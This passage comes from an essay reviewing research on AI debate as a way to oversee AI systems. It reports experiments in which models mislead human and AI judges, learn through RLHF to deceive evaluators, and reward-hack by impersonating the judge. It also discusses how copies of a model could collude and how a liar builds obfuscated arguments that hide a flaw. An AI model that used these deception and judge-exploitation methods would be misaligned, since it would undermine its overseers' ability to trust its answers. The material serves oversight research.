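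These estimates aren't forecasts for real debates, because quiz takers never heard both sides of the same question and the calculation leaves out rebuttal, the main reason for having a debate. The quiz also had no hidden story or certified quotes, and people already knew many of the answers.

The two effects don't have to cancel, either. Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second experiment with the model DeepSeek v3, using statements about conspiracies and personal finance. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers, and was no more persuasive than people. Its arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, and here it was clearly more persuasive than people. If people working alone again scored about 70%, the same calculation gives only 63% for DeepSeek against itself. The researchers note that a high starting score leaves more room to mislead people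 than to help them, which might explain part of this. Expressing the results as odds partly corrects for that, but arguing for the wrong answer still has the larger effect.

A model could thus be more persuasive when it lies than when it tells the truth, even though its ability is the same in both cases, at least with listeners who have no informed opponent to help them. The balance could be different again in more capable models. The companies that made the models in these trials hadn't trained them specifically to win debates, and a model much better than any person at finding arguments might be almost as persuasive under a word limit as without one. For a particular model, developers could first measure how far it moves judges towards the right answer and towards the wrong one under the same turn limits, then add the opponent to see whether rebuttal closes any gap.

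## Debaters selected or trained to win over the judge

Under the original debate proposal, AI debaters would also train to win. In this method, known as self-play, the model argues against a copy of itself, and training makes the winning kind of argument more likely. Quanta Magazine reports that Irving compared debate to the self-play that has helped AI systems get better at games. A liar trained this way might find weaknesses in the judge that no student would, although the honest debater would get the same training.

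### What training adds to practice

The debaters in the 2023 reading experiment got feedback after every debate, which is valuable because a person can often tell from one lost debate why the judge didn't believe them. But each debater played the liar only about eight times, which left little room to try unusual lies, and the judges were getting feedback too.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model on the same kind of debate with far more attempts. The model debated a copy of itself twice on each of 1,252 questions, once to train each side. Whenever the side in training had to speak, the software sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both. Each debater had two turns, so each debate had four endings, and the judge scored all of them. This produced about 10,000 scored endings (1,252 ×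 2 × 4), half of them from training the side with the wrong answer. The researchers then repeated the process with the improved model.

A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's answer at the endings that followed. Training compared the two speeches from each branching point. If their rewards were r₁ and r₂, the target probability for preferring the first was

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

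Suppose the judge ends up 70% confident after one speech and 50% confident after the other. The target probability of preferring the first speech is then about 80%, so training pushes the model towards it. This calculation does not depend on whether the speech was true or why it persuaded the judge.

Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a weakness in the judge that nobody has noticed. Reward hacking is when a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in a model that learned to solve maths problems for an AI judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces the human raters in RLHF with a model.) By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions impersonated another participant in the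 exchange, such as the judge. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The judge in that experiment was also frozen, so it never learned from its mistakes. A student judge who fell for a trick could find out the same day and be ready for it in later debates. A trained liar therefore has an advantage over a student liar beyond getting more attempts, at least until developers update the judge.

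### Picking the best of several drafts

Before training debaters, researchers tried best-of-N selection, which takes fewer resources and leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N drafts of a speech, a scorer estimates which one the judge will find most persuasive, and the debater submits it. A patient student could also write several drafts and choose one, but would have to guess how the judge would react to each.

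An invented example shows how the same selection can affect consultancy and debate differently. Suppose one in 20 drafts for the wrong answer contains a lie that the judge would believe, and one in five drafts for the right answer contains a quotation that defeats any such lie. The scorer always recognizes both, and the judge makes no other mistakes. A dishonest consultant then wins if at least one of N drafts contains such a lie, which has probability 1 − 0.95^N. A dishonest debater also needs all N of the opponent's drafts to lack the quotation, so it wins with probability (1 − 0.95^N) × 0.8^N. The last column of the table shows the result if only one in 100 honest drafts contains the quotation.

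| Drafts per side | Dishonest consultant wins | Liar wins debate, common quotation | Liar wins debate, rare quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 8% | 18% |
| 16 | 56% | 2% | 48% |
| 256 | 100% | 0% | 8% |

When the quotation is common, using 16 drafts makes the judge much less accurate in consultancy and slightly more accurate in debate. When it is rare, 16 drafts reduce accuracy in debate almost as much as in consultancy, and debate accuracy recovers only after hundreds of drafts. In both cases, the liar in a debate does better at first and then worse as the number of drafts grows, so testing only a narrow range could easily suggest the wrong trend. If the quotation doesn't exist, the liar keeps improving with more drafts.

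*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* describes the largest test of best-of-N selection from this period. The debaters were four models from 2023, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, and the questions came from the science fiction stories in *QuALITY*. The scorer was GPT-4-Turbo, which had no access to the story and was instructed to pick what the judge would prefer. The researchers also tried critique and refinement, in which a model writes several critiques of a draft, the scorer picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to revise the draft. This made debaters more persuasive, but less so than best-of-N did.

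Combining the models and methods gave 20 debaters, who played a tournament. The researchers rated each debater's persuasiveness on the Elo scale, where a debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A 100-point rating lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Each debater also had separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Debaters generally did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. So when copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were more accurate if that debater was more persuasive.

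By contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. The researchers suggest that models trained with human feedback start out bad at defending falsehoods, and that selection gives them a chance to find deceptive approaches that work.

The final comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts:

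| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Human judges were thus slightly more accurate than the 84% measured with student debaters. This may not be because GPT-4-Turbo was worse at lying than the students, since the researchers used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and kept only 21 of the 30 judges they had recruited.

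The tournament may also be limited evidence about optimization against the judge. Persuasiveness depended most on which model was arguing, so the rise in judge accuracy partly reflects differences in model quality. Better models also used more genuine quotations, which would help a judge however the drafts were scored. GPT-4-Turbo stopped becoming more persuasive beyond 16 drafts. Models defending wrong answers often conceded, which the researchers made less common by revising the instructions and choosing questions with plausible wrong answers.

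*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports a less encouraging result from a wider test, with nine sets of questions that include some on mathematics, logic and images. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to make Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive, but judges were about as accurate as with a single draft. The researchers considered this a mildly negative sign for debate training, because choosing among drafts is supposed to approximate it. However, Gemini chose its own drafts, so they weren't selected to exploit the weaker judges' particular mistakes. Judges were somewhat more accurate with stronger debaters, mainly on questions where the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't.

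The same study also tested a model defending the answer it would have chosen itself. Gemini chose the right answer between 71% and 88% of the time, depending on the kind of task. When it argued alone as a consultant, judges found it about as convincing when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When a second debater defended the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. If developers trained the model on the consultancy verdicts, they would reinforce its existing errors.

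In those cases, Gemini was presumably mistaken, not lying. But a deceptive AI could choose which questions to lie about, and would prefer those where the truth is hard to defend. The student liars had to defend whatever wrong answer the experimenters assigned.

### Training on people's approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model affects the people evaluating it when nobody argues the other side. They first trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to imitate the answers and arguments of the 2023 debaters, the people whose adequacy as liars is in question. They then trained this rough copy to maximize predicted human approval, without telling it to deceive anyone.

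They did this twice on *QuALITY*, with different predictors of approval. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about the stories, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. A similar experiment on programming rewarded code for passing two simple tests, which approximated how people check programs. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork saw the passage with the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

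| Training | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, story judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but people approved its answers more often. When the model had been trained on the story judgments, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes with both the original and trained models, so they hadn't become lazier. Between 71% and 76% of evaluators on the reading task made more errors with the trained models, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

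When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and its remaining mistakes misled people much less often. The model therefore became misleading because of the flawed reward, not just because training made it better at writing arguments.

They also found that a model that learns to mislead can differ from one that researchers make deceptive on purpose. A detector that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than guessing on their model. Experiments with assigned liars, human or AI, might similarly miss the kind of deception that a model learns by itself.

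This is the clearest evidence that an untrained human is a weak stand-in for an optimized AI liar, but it applies only to settings like consultancy, because the evaluators heard no opponent. No software checked the quotations, and the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing than the untrained model's. A small model's imitation of a student is also presumably less persuasive than the student, so some of the increase may only have made up for that difference.

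### Training both debaters

Arnesen and colleagues used the same reading task but brought back an opponent. Their debater was another small model, Llama 3 8B, first trained to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without fine-tuning, it had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though half of them were defending the wrong answer.

Self-play raised the model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The fully trained debater beat the starting version 82.5% of the time. On 433 questions kept out of training, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when they saw debates between copies of the trained debater than between copies of the starting version. The researchers hadn't rewarded the model for helping the judge find the truth or trained the judge on its debates.

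Consultancy training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge came to accept about half of their answers, up from 36%, with no clear change in overall accuracy. We can use these figures to estimate how often the judge accepted lies. If T is how often the judge accepts a right answer and F how often it accepts a wrong one, accuracy is (T + 1 − F)/2. Accuracy averaged 68%, so T − F is 36 points. If that gap stayed the same throughout training, T rose from 54% to 68% and F from 18% to 32%. By this estimate, lies succeeded almost twice as often after training, but this didn't lower overall accuracy because the judge also accepted right answers more often.

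The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting version. The trained consultants seem to have quoted less, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. Training against an opponent apparently makes evidence more worthwhile, because a bare assertion looks worse beside a well-supported one.

However, the debaters' rebuttals don't seem to have helped. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge a pair of consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's speeches. Accuracy was 75%, only two points below debate. Averaging the judge's separate verdicts on the two consultants gave 72%. Debates with one turn each, which left no room for rebuttal, produced verdicts as accurate as those with two. So most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge compare two cases, and perhaps from what the debaters had learned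 by competing. Either the honest debaters were bad at exposing lies, or the lies were too weak to need rebutting.

Kenton and colleagues trained a much stronger model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and didn't use hidden information. The model played both a generator, which solved a maths problem, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. This rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of a falsehood whenever the solution was right, though nobody assigned it a wrong answer in advance.

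| Training method | Best accuracy of the generator |
|---|---|
| AI judge, generator alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge, generator and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. That gain was only two points, but without the critic, the generator's accuracy also fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key couldn't see the peak and stop there. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer.

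This comparison isolates the effect of an opponent better than the reading experiments do, because the starting model, judge and problems were the same. However, to keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. These changes may have delayed some of the hacking, although the generator's accuracy had leveled off by the time training ended.

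The model hacked the judge faster when the judge saw two independent solutions side by side than when it saw only one. Comparison had provided most of the benefit in the results for paired consultants, but those consultants always defended different answers, so the judge could count on one of them being right. Two independent solutions can both be wrong in the same way. Critics that didn't learn along with the generator also failed to help in early trials.

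A critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to 150 words, about the length of a turn in the student debates. They also describe a concurrent experiment by another group in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

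To test a less capable judge, they then prevented theirs from reasoning at length. The critic responded by bluffing, and often succeeded. Letting the generator reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the better judge and no reply. In this experiment, rebuttal did help when the lies were bold enough to need it.

### Whether tricks that work on AI judges work on people

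Human judgments are too slow and expensive for scoring thousands of attempts, so these experiments trained or selected debaters with an AI judge or a model of human approval. Debaters may therefore learn to exploit mistakes that people don't make, or fail to learn to exploit ones that people do make.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that the effect of debate can vary greatly between judges. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The AI judge GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. That drop could be chance (p = 0.07), and both models had less to gain than people because they knew more at the start. But if debate does make Sonnet 4 less accurate, a developer who used it as a judge in training would sometimes reward liars for talking it out of correct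 answers.

The Opus debaters received only instructions, with no training against any of these judges, so the experiment doesn't show how people would fare against a debater trained over thousands of debates to beat an AI judge.

Arnesen and colleagues have some evidence on whether persuasiveness carries over from one judge to another. They showed their trained models' speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they may have learned what worked on one particular judge. But both judges came from OpenAI, and a debater who persuades two judges hasn't necessarily informed either of them. A model trained only on predicted approval misled the evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues, so tricks learned by a model arguing without an opponent can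 carry over to people too.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested people in debates where one side used such tricks. Two AI debaters argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, such as mistaking length or jargon for quality. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards that side and moved none the other way. This crude selection for arguments that swayed AI judges also worked on people. Among 369 human judges, who each read one debate, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

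That figure is half the difference between rewriting one side and rewriting the other, so moving the manipulation from one debater to the opponent would change the share of judges who believe a given debater by about 17 points. The effect didn't depend on having the truth, since the researchers rewrote both kinds of accusation equally often. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself, though the estimates were all between 7 and 11 points.

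Style can evidently sway people even when an opponent is present. But the opponents in these debates were at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponents couldn't point out a fallacy that appeared only in the new version. In self-play, the opponent would see the new argument and could answer it, or learn to use the same style. The experiment is closer to a match between a manipulative debater and an inexperienced one than to a match between two trained copies of the same model.

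### Did the training look hard enough for lies?

Optimizing a single speaker misled people badly in one experiment and made AI judges less accurate in others. Optimizing both debaters has mostly left judges as accurate as before or slightly more so, as long as the researchers kept the critic from winning by length alone. One explanation is that many tricks help a true answer as much as a false one. Suppose a confident tone adds 50 Elo points to any argument. If both debaters learn it, the gap between their ratings stays the same, and so does the judge's accuracy. Any remaining advantage comes from what only one side can do. In the reading debates, only the honest side can quote a passage that actually supports its answer.

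The other explanation is that training hasn't found the best lies yet, which is the danger Michael and colleagues saw in relying on debaters with honesty training. Several of the experiments could have missed such lies. Selecting from 16 drafts can only find lies that the model already writes fairly often. If the model produces a lie once in a million tries, even a training run with 10,000 attempts has only a 1% chance of including it, and training can't reinforce a lie that never occurs. A more capable AI might think of the same lie straight away by reasoning about the judge. The models that conceded in the best-of-N tournament had honesty training, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* acknowledges that such training may also have held back its dishonest debaters. Arnesen and colleagues used a small model and don't rule out that stronger ones would find ways to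 confuse the judge.

The maths experiment partly answers the objection. In their main runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it hardly ever did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. So enough reward can overcome an instruction to be honest. We don't know whether it would as easily overcome the deeper honesty training that companies give their models.

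The reverse also happened when the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers. It learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. The proposal for debate predicts this result. The researchers acknowledge that the test is mild, since an instruction is much easier to unlearn than a goal. But a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge continued to believe it.

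The researchers also checked whether the debaters had stopped improving. They matched each version of one player with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, because the win rate in self-play can stay steady while both debaters improve equally fast. The generator made clear progress until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no consistent gains after that. The researchers saw no clear signs of cycling, where each player abandons a strategy and later returns to it.

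This is better evidence than a fixed number of drafts provides, but a debater can stop improving well short of the best strategy. For example, the critic had abilities it wasn't using. It became good at classifying solutions as right or wrong when the researchers trained it on the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from. Such a judge makes it hard for a debater to learn better honest arguments, and may make it just as hard to discover better lies.

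To estimate W(h), the lowest accuracy that any liar can produce against a particular honest debater, researchers would have to hold that debater fixed and train new liars against it, preferably starting from models without honesty training. Debates between neighbouring versions from one training run don't provide this estimate, because those versions are likely to share the same blind spots. Researchers would also have to measure accuracy over a wide range of effort. In the invented example with the common quotation, a team that compared one draft with four would conclude that optimization makes debate worse, while a team that compared one with 16 would conclude the opposite.

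## When the liar is stronger, and when equal skill still favors the lie

In the 2023 reading debates, the liar and the honest debater came from the same small group of people, so on average they argued equally well. An AI liar might argue better than its honest opponent. It might also win without arguing better, because some false answers are easier to defend than the true ones. The phrase "equal skill" tends to obscure the difference between these two possibilities, which need different remedies.

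The Elo scale helps to keep them apart. Suppose that defending the truth is worth *t* points to whoever does it, and that the liar is *s* points more skilled than the honest debater. If the two effects simply add, which is an assumption, the judge is right with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(t − s)/400)).

With equally skilled debaters, *s* is zero. The judges' 84% accuracy in the reading debates then implies a *t* of about 288 points, and a more skilled liar would lower that accuracy as follows:

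| Liar's lead in skill | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 200 | 62% |
| 300 | 48% |

A lead of that size is plausible. The debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained by self-play beat its own starting version 82.5% of the time, a lead of 269 points, though an AI judged those debates. But if *t* is zero or negative for some kind of question, judges do no better than chance on it, even when the debaters are equally skilled.

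### One model on both sides

People who worry that the liar will be stronger are usually told that one model can play both sides. This helps because copies of a model are more evenly matched than any pair of hired people, but it can fail in two ways.

Two copies of the same model might collude. They have no reason to within a single debate, because one gains what the other loses. But a model that wants a particular falsehood accepted could argue as well as it can when assigned the false answer and weakly when assigned the true one. Training would penalize the weak arguments as long as the model sometimes argued well for the true answer and was rewarded for it, but nothing would penalize them after training ended.

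Two models can also agree on a falsehood without colluding. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes a setup in which agents pick answers in turn and debate only if their answers differ. Each agent wants the human to choose its answer and cares only slightly about whether the human is right. With two agents, two possible answers and enough rounds to overcome the human's initial opinion, both agents give whichever answer is easier to support, true or false, even if they would slightly prefer the human to choose the other one. An agent that picks the losing side of a debate gets almost nothing, so the first agent picks the answer that would win and the second picks the same one.

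The preprint is short, and the human it models ignores that the agents select their evidence, but its result is a useful warning about a negative *t*. Experimenters could force a debate by assigning opposite answers, but the judge would still tend to choose the wrong one.

The reply can also fail when one side has a harder job, even if the debaters are equally able. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* points out that a debater assigned a false statement has to argue consistently against its own knowledge and construct evidence for the statement, which handicaps the liar. Carro and colleagues note that a debater who sincerely believed the wrong answer might argue for it as well as the opponent argued for the right one, which would undermine the central premise of debate. They also found that the second speaker had a significant advantage in debates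 with alternating turns. Experimenters can remove that advantage by swapping the order or having both sides write at once.

The honest debater may also have the harder job, because finding the mistake in an argument can take far more work than making it. Matching debaters by skill does not remove this problem, which people encountered in 2019.

### Measuring strength and the pull of the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure of how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. They call it the agent score difference:

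ASD = log p₁ − log p₀.

Here p₁ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p₀ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. In their example, the judge gives the truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and the lying agent's answer 0.6, so the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The logarithms here are natural, and the experiments use a squared-error version. A score of zero means that an agent does equally well by lying or telling the truth.

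They prefer the agent score difference to judge accuracy because a judge can be accurate for the wrong reason. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on school math problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be right equally often. But that judge would have believed a lie just as readily, so the agent score difference would be zero.

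Using shares of verdicts as probabilities, the formula gives the 2023 reading experiment scores of log(0.84/0.16), or 1.66, for debate and log(0.88/0.40), or 0.79, for consultancy. In the earlier invented case of a harder-working liar, where debate accuracy fell to 75% and 70% of consultants' lies succeeded, the scores are 1.10 and 0.23. Debate leads by 0.87 in both cases, but its lead in accuracy grows from 10 to 16 percentage points. Whether a stronger liar widens debate's advantage can therefore depend on the scale used.

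Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school math problems. The judge was the small model GPT-4o mini, and the debaters were two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored below a baseline in which the judge answered without help, which suggests that questioning a lone adviser made this judge easier to mislead. The agent score difference was also higher for more capable debaters, which the researchers take as a sign that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve.

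I'd put less weight on that trend than they do, for a reason that lies in the arithmetic.

The benchmark measures a debater's capability by its expected score, weighted by how often it would choose each side, and a model may mostly choose the side that scores higher. When such a model debates a copy of itself, its expected score is high exactly when the judge tends to believe the truth. Some of the correlation could therefore come from how capability is defined. The results also track the debaters' overall ability, not a gap between the honest side and the liar. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on current models simulating misaligned behavior reasonably well when told to, which is the same problem that hired human liars raise.

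*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) examines capability gaps between debaters. In its debates, models answer a question, see another model's answer and can then revise their own. It compares nine pairings of different models with debates among copies of one model. In the six pairings that passed its threshold for a capability gap, an honest partner raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. An adversarial partner turned right answers into wrong ones 10.2 points more often and lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, though the drop in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.09). In the other three pairings, accuracy changed by about half a point or less with either kind of partner.

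Stronger models were thus more influential whether they were helping or misleading. That fits the earlier estimates from the quiz experiment, in which replacing only the liar with an AI hurt accuracy and replacing both debaters restored it. But these models were influencing each other, not a judge who hears both sides, so the effect sizes may not carry over to debate. Researchers could measure *t* and *s* properly by running all four pairings of honest debater and liar with a weak and a strong model, using the same judges throughout.

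### The physics debates

The clearest case of a lie withstanding an equally skilled honest opponent comes from OpenAI. *Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues spent the second half of 2019 looking for debate rules under which honesty reliably wins. They ran debates, tried to exploit the rules, changed them to fix whatever had gone wrong, and started again.

The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, which has short, tricky problems with little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters understood their questions well, but attentive judges often got them wrong. The team had also tried debates about a hidden text, much like the later reading experiments, but preferred physics because it forces the judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90%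 of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

The early debates were free-form, and they didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Liars dodged questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice were denser in some places than others. The liar pretended not to understand, asked for a definition and added a new question to change the subject.

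The team responded with a recursive format. Each debater supports their position with two to four short claims, and the opponent objects to some of them. The next round covers only one of those objections, and this repeats until the disagreement is narrow enough for the judge to settle. To be cautious, the team let the liar choose which objection to pursue.

Liars then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The liar could switch meanings depending on which step the honest debater attacked, and the honest debater had few characters to explain the switch.

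Cross-examination was the fix for debaters shifting their definitions. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which has no record of what happened later and so can't adjust its answers to fit. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team proposed substitutes, such as questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

The team first encountered the problem it couldn't fix in a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Beth Barnes played both sides, so the debaters were equally skilled. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure this argument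 was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a general way for a liar to build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. The liar picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to help if the judge accepts it. The liar then defends that claim in the same way and repeats the process many times, without needing to know which claims are false.

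A logical version shows why the flaw is hard to find. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A with an even chance of being true and argues for "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The liar can split each of them again in the same way, turning a true claim into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false. After seven rounds, the liar has 128 claims, exactly one of which is false.

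As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. This is a demonstration, and they don't report how often such arguments fooled judges. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically, and that AI models might be able to use the strategy even though people aren't naturally very good at it.

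In this episode, people found a strategy that defeated a carefully designed protocol, so a human liar isn't necessarily too weak to expose a basic problem. But these people were researchers whose job was to break the rules, and they had months to do it. A student who plays the liar eight times for an hourly wage is much less likely to find such a strategy.

### A hundred steps and one flaw

Suppose a liar's argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow, and exactly one is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaw is, so the honest debater can only pick steps at random for the judge to check. The judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw.

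| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw | Judge's belief that the argument is sound if no flaw turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 90.9% |

A debate that examines only one step will therefore miss the flaw 99 times in 100, and the judge will learn almost nothing from a miss. If the honest debater knew where the flaw was, one check would be enough. More effort from the honest debater doesn't help here, though it could have helped in the reading debates that judges got wrong because the honest debater had missed a useful passage.

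The judge can't reject every long argument that nobody can fully vouch for, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest physics arguments as trees of claims, and one or both had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. A liar can respond by insisting that such an argument has a flaw somewhere. The judge then sees much the same thing as before: a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and a checked step that turns out to be fine.

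Asking debaters for probabilities helps only in principle. Suppose the honest debater gives each step a 99% chance of being right and the liar gives it 99.99%. If the number closer to the outcome wins each debate, the liar wins 99 times in 100. A logarithmic scoring rule penalizes overconfidence, so the liar gains 0.01 points on the honest debater when the step is right but loses 4.6 when it's wrong, for an average loss of about 0.04. But the judge has to be extremely reliable about individual steps for such a small difference to affect the result. In the honest argument trees, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

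Some obfuscated arguments look suspicious. A liar could argue that a huge number is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some point and none above it. Fast tests can prove that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater would know that one of the two claims is wrong but not which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example is a real problem, since the judge might learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor means little. In physics, an expert may be suspicious only because they have sensed, after many problems, that a certain approach gets messy, which is hard to explain to someone who has never solved such a problem.

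### Why the problem didn't show up in the reading debates

Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their reading debates. Much of the reason is probably that an honest debater who has read the whole story can check almost any claim against the text. If the liar invents a motive for a character, the honest debater knows which claim to attack and can quote the passage that contradicts it. Debaters in the physics debates had no document in which to look up the faulty step.

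The format also left too little room for a 100-step argument, since each debater wrote about 300 words in total. Even questions that need more than a few sentences of context have answers that depend on a handful of passages rather than on a long argument in which every step matters.

The liars may also not have thought of it, or not have had enough practice to make it work. The reading experiments don't show which of these explanations is right. Either way, the 84% accuracy in those experiments is weak evidence about questions whose answers an AI knows through expertise it can't lay out in a short argument. Developers would most want help from debate on those questions.

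A better test would use long technical arguments and pay liars for flaws that the honest debater can't locate. Experimenters could then show the arguments to new experts and record how long each takes to find the flaw. If the experts usually find it quickly, the problem was the honest debaters; otherwise, it was the protocol.

### Rules that keep the flaw from hiding

Theorists study whether honesty wins when both debaters play as well as they can (the equilibrium value V from the opening section). Irving and colleagues' original proof assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power, so they could find any flaw and obfuscation never arose. Theorists have since designed protocols meant to work without that assumption.

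In Holland and colleagues' restatement of doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, debater A writes out every step of an argument and gives a probability for each step's outcome. Debater B can stop at any point and challenge the latest probability, and the judge then checks only that step. The two-in-three guarantee from the opening section comes from this protocol, so an honest A with a true claim wins at equilibrium. In the 100-step example, B can check all 100 steps and point the judge to the bad one.

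This works only if the whole argument is short enough for the debaters to write out in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Under the doubly-efficient rules, the AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The theorem also requires that small errors in the steps have a limited effect on the conclusion, measured by a constant K. Even when K is 1, the proof has the judge draw roughly 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. That is impractical, so the result is better taken as showing what is possible in principle.

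Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose prover-estimator debate, which keeps the recursion but changes who has to find the error. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and her reward grows the further off it is.

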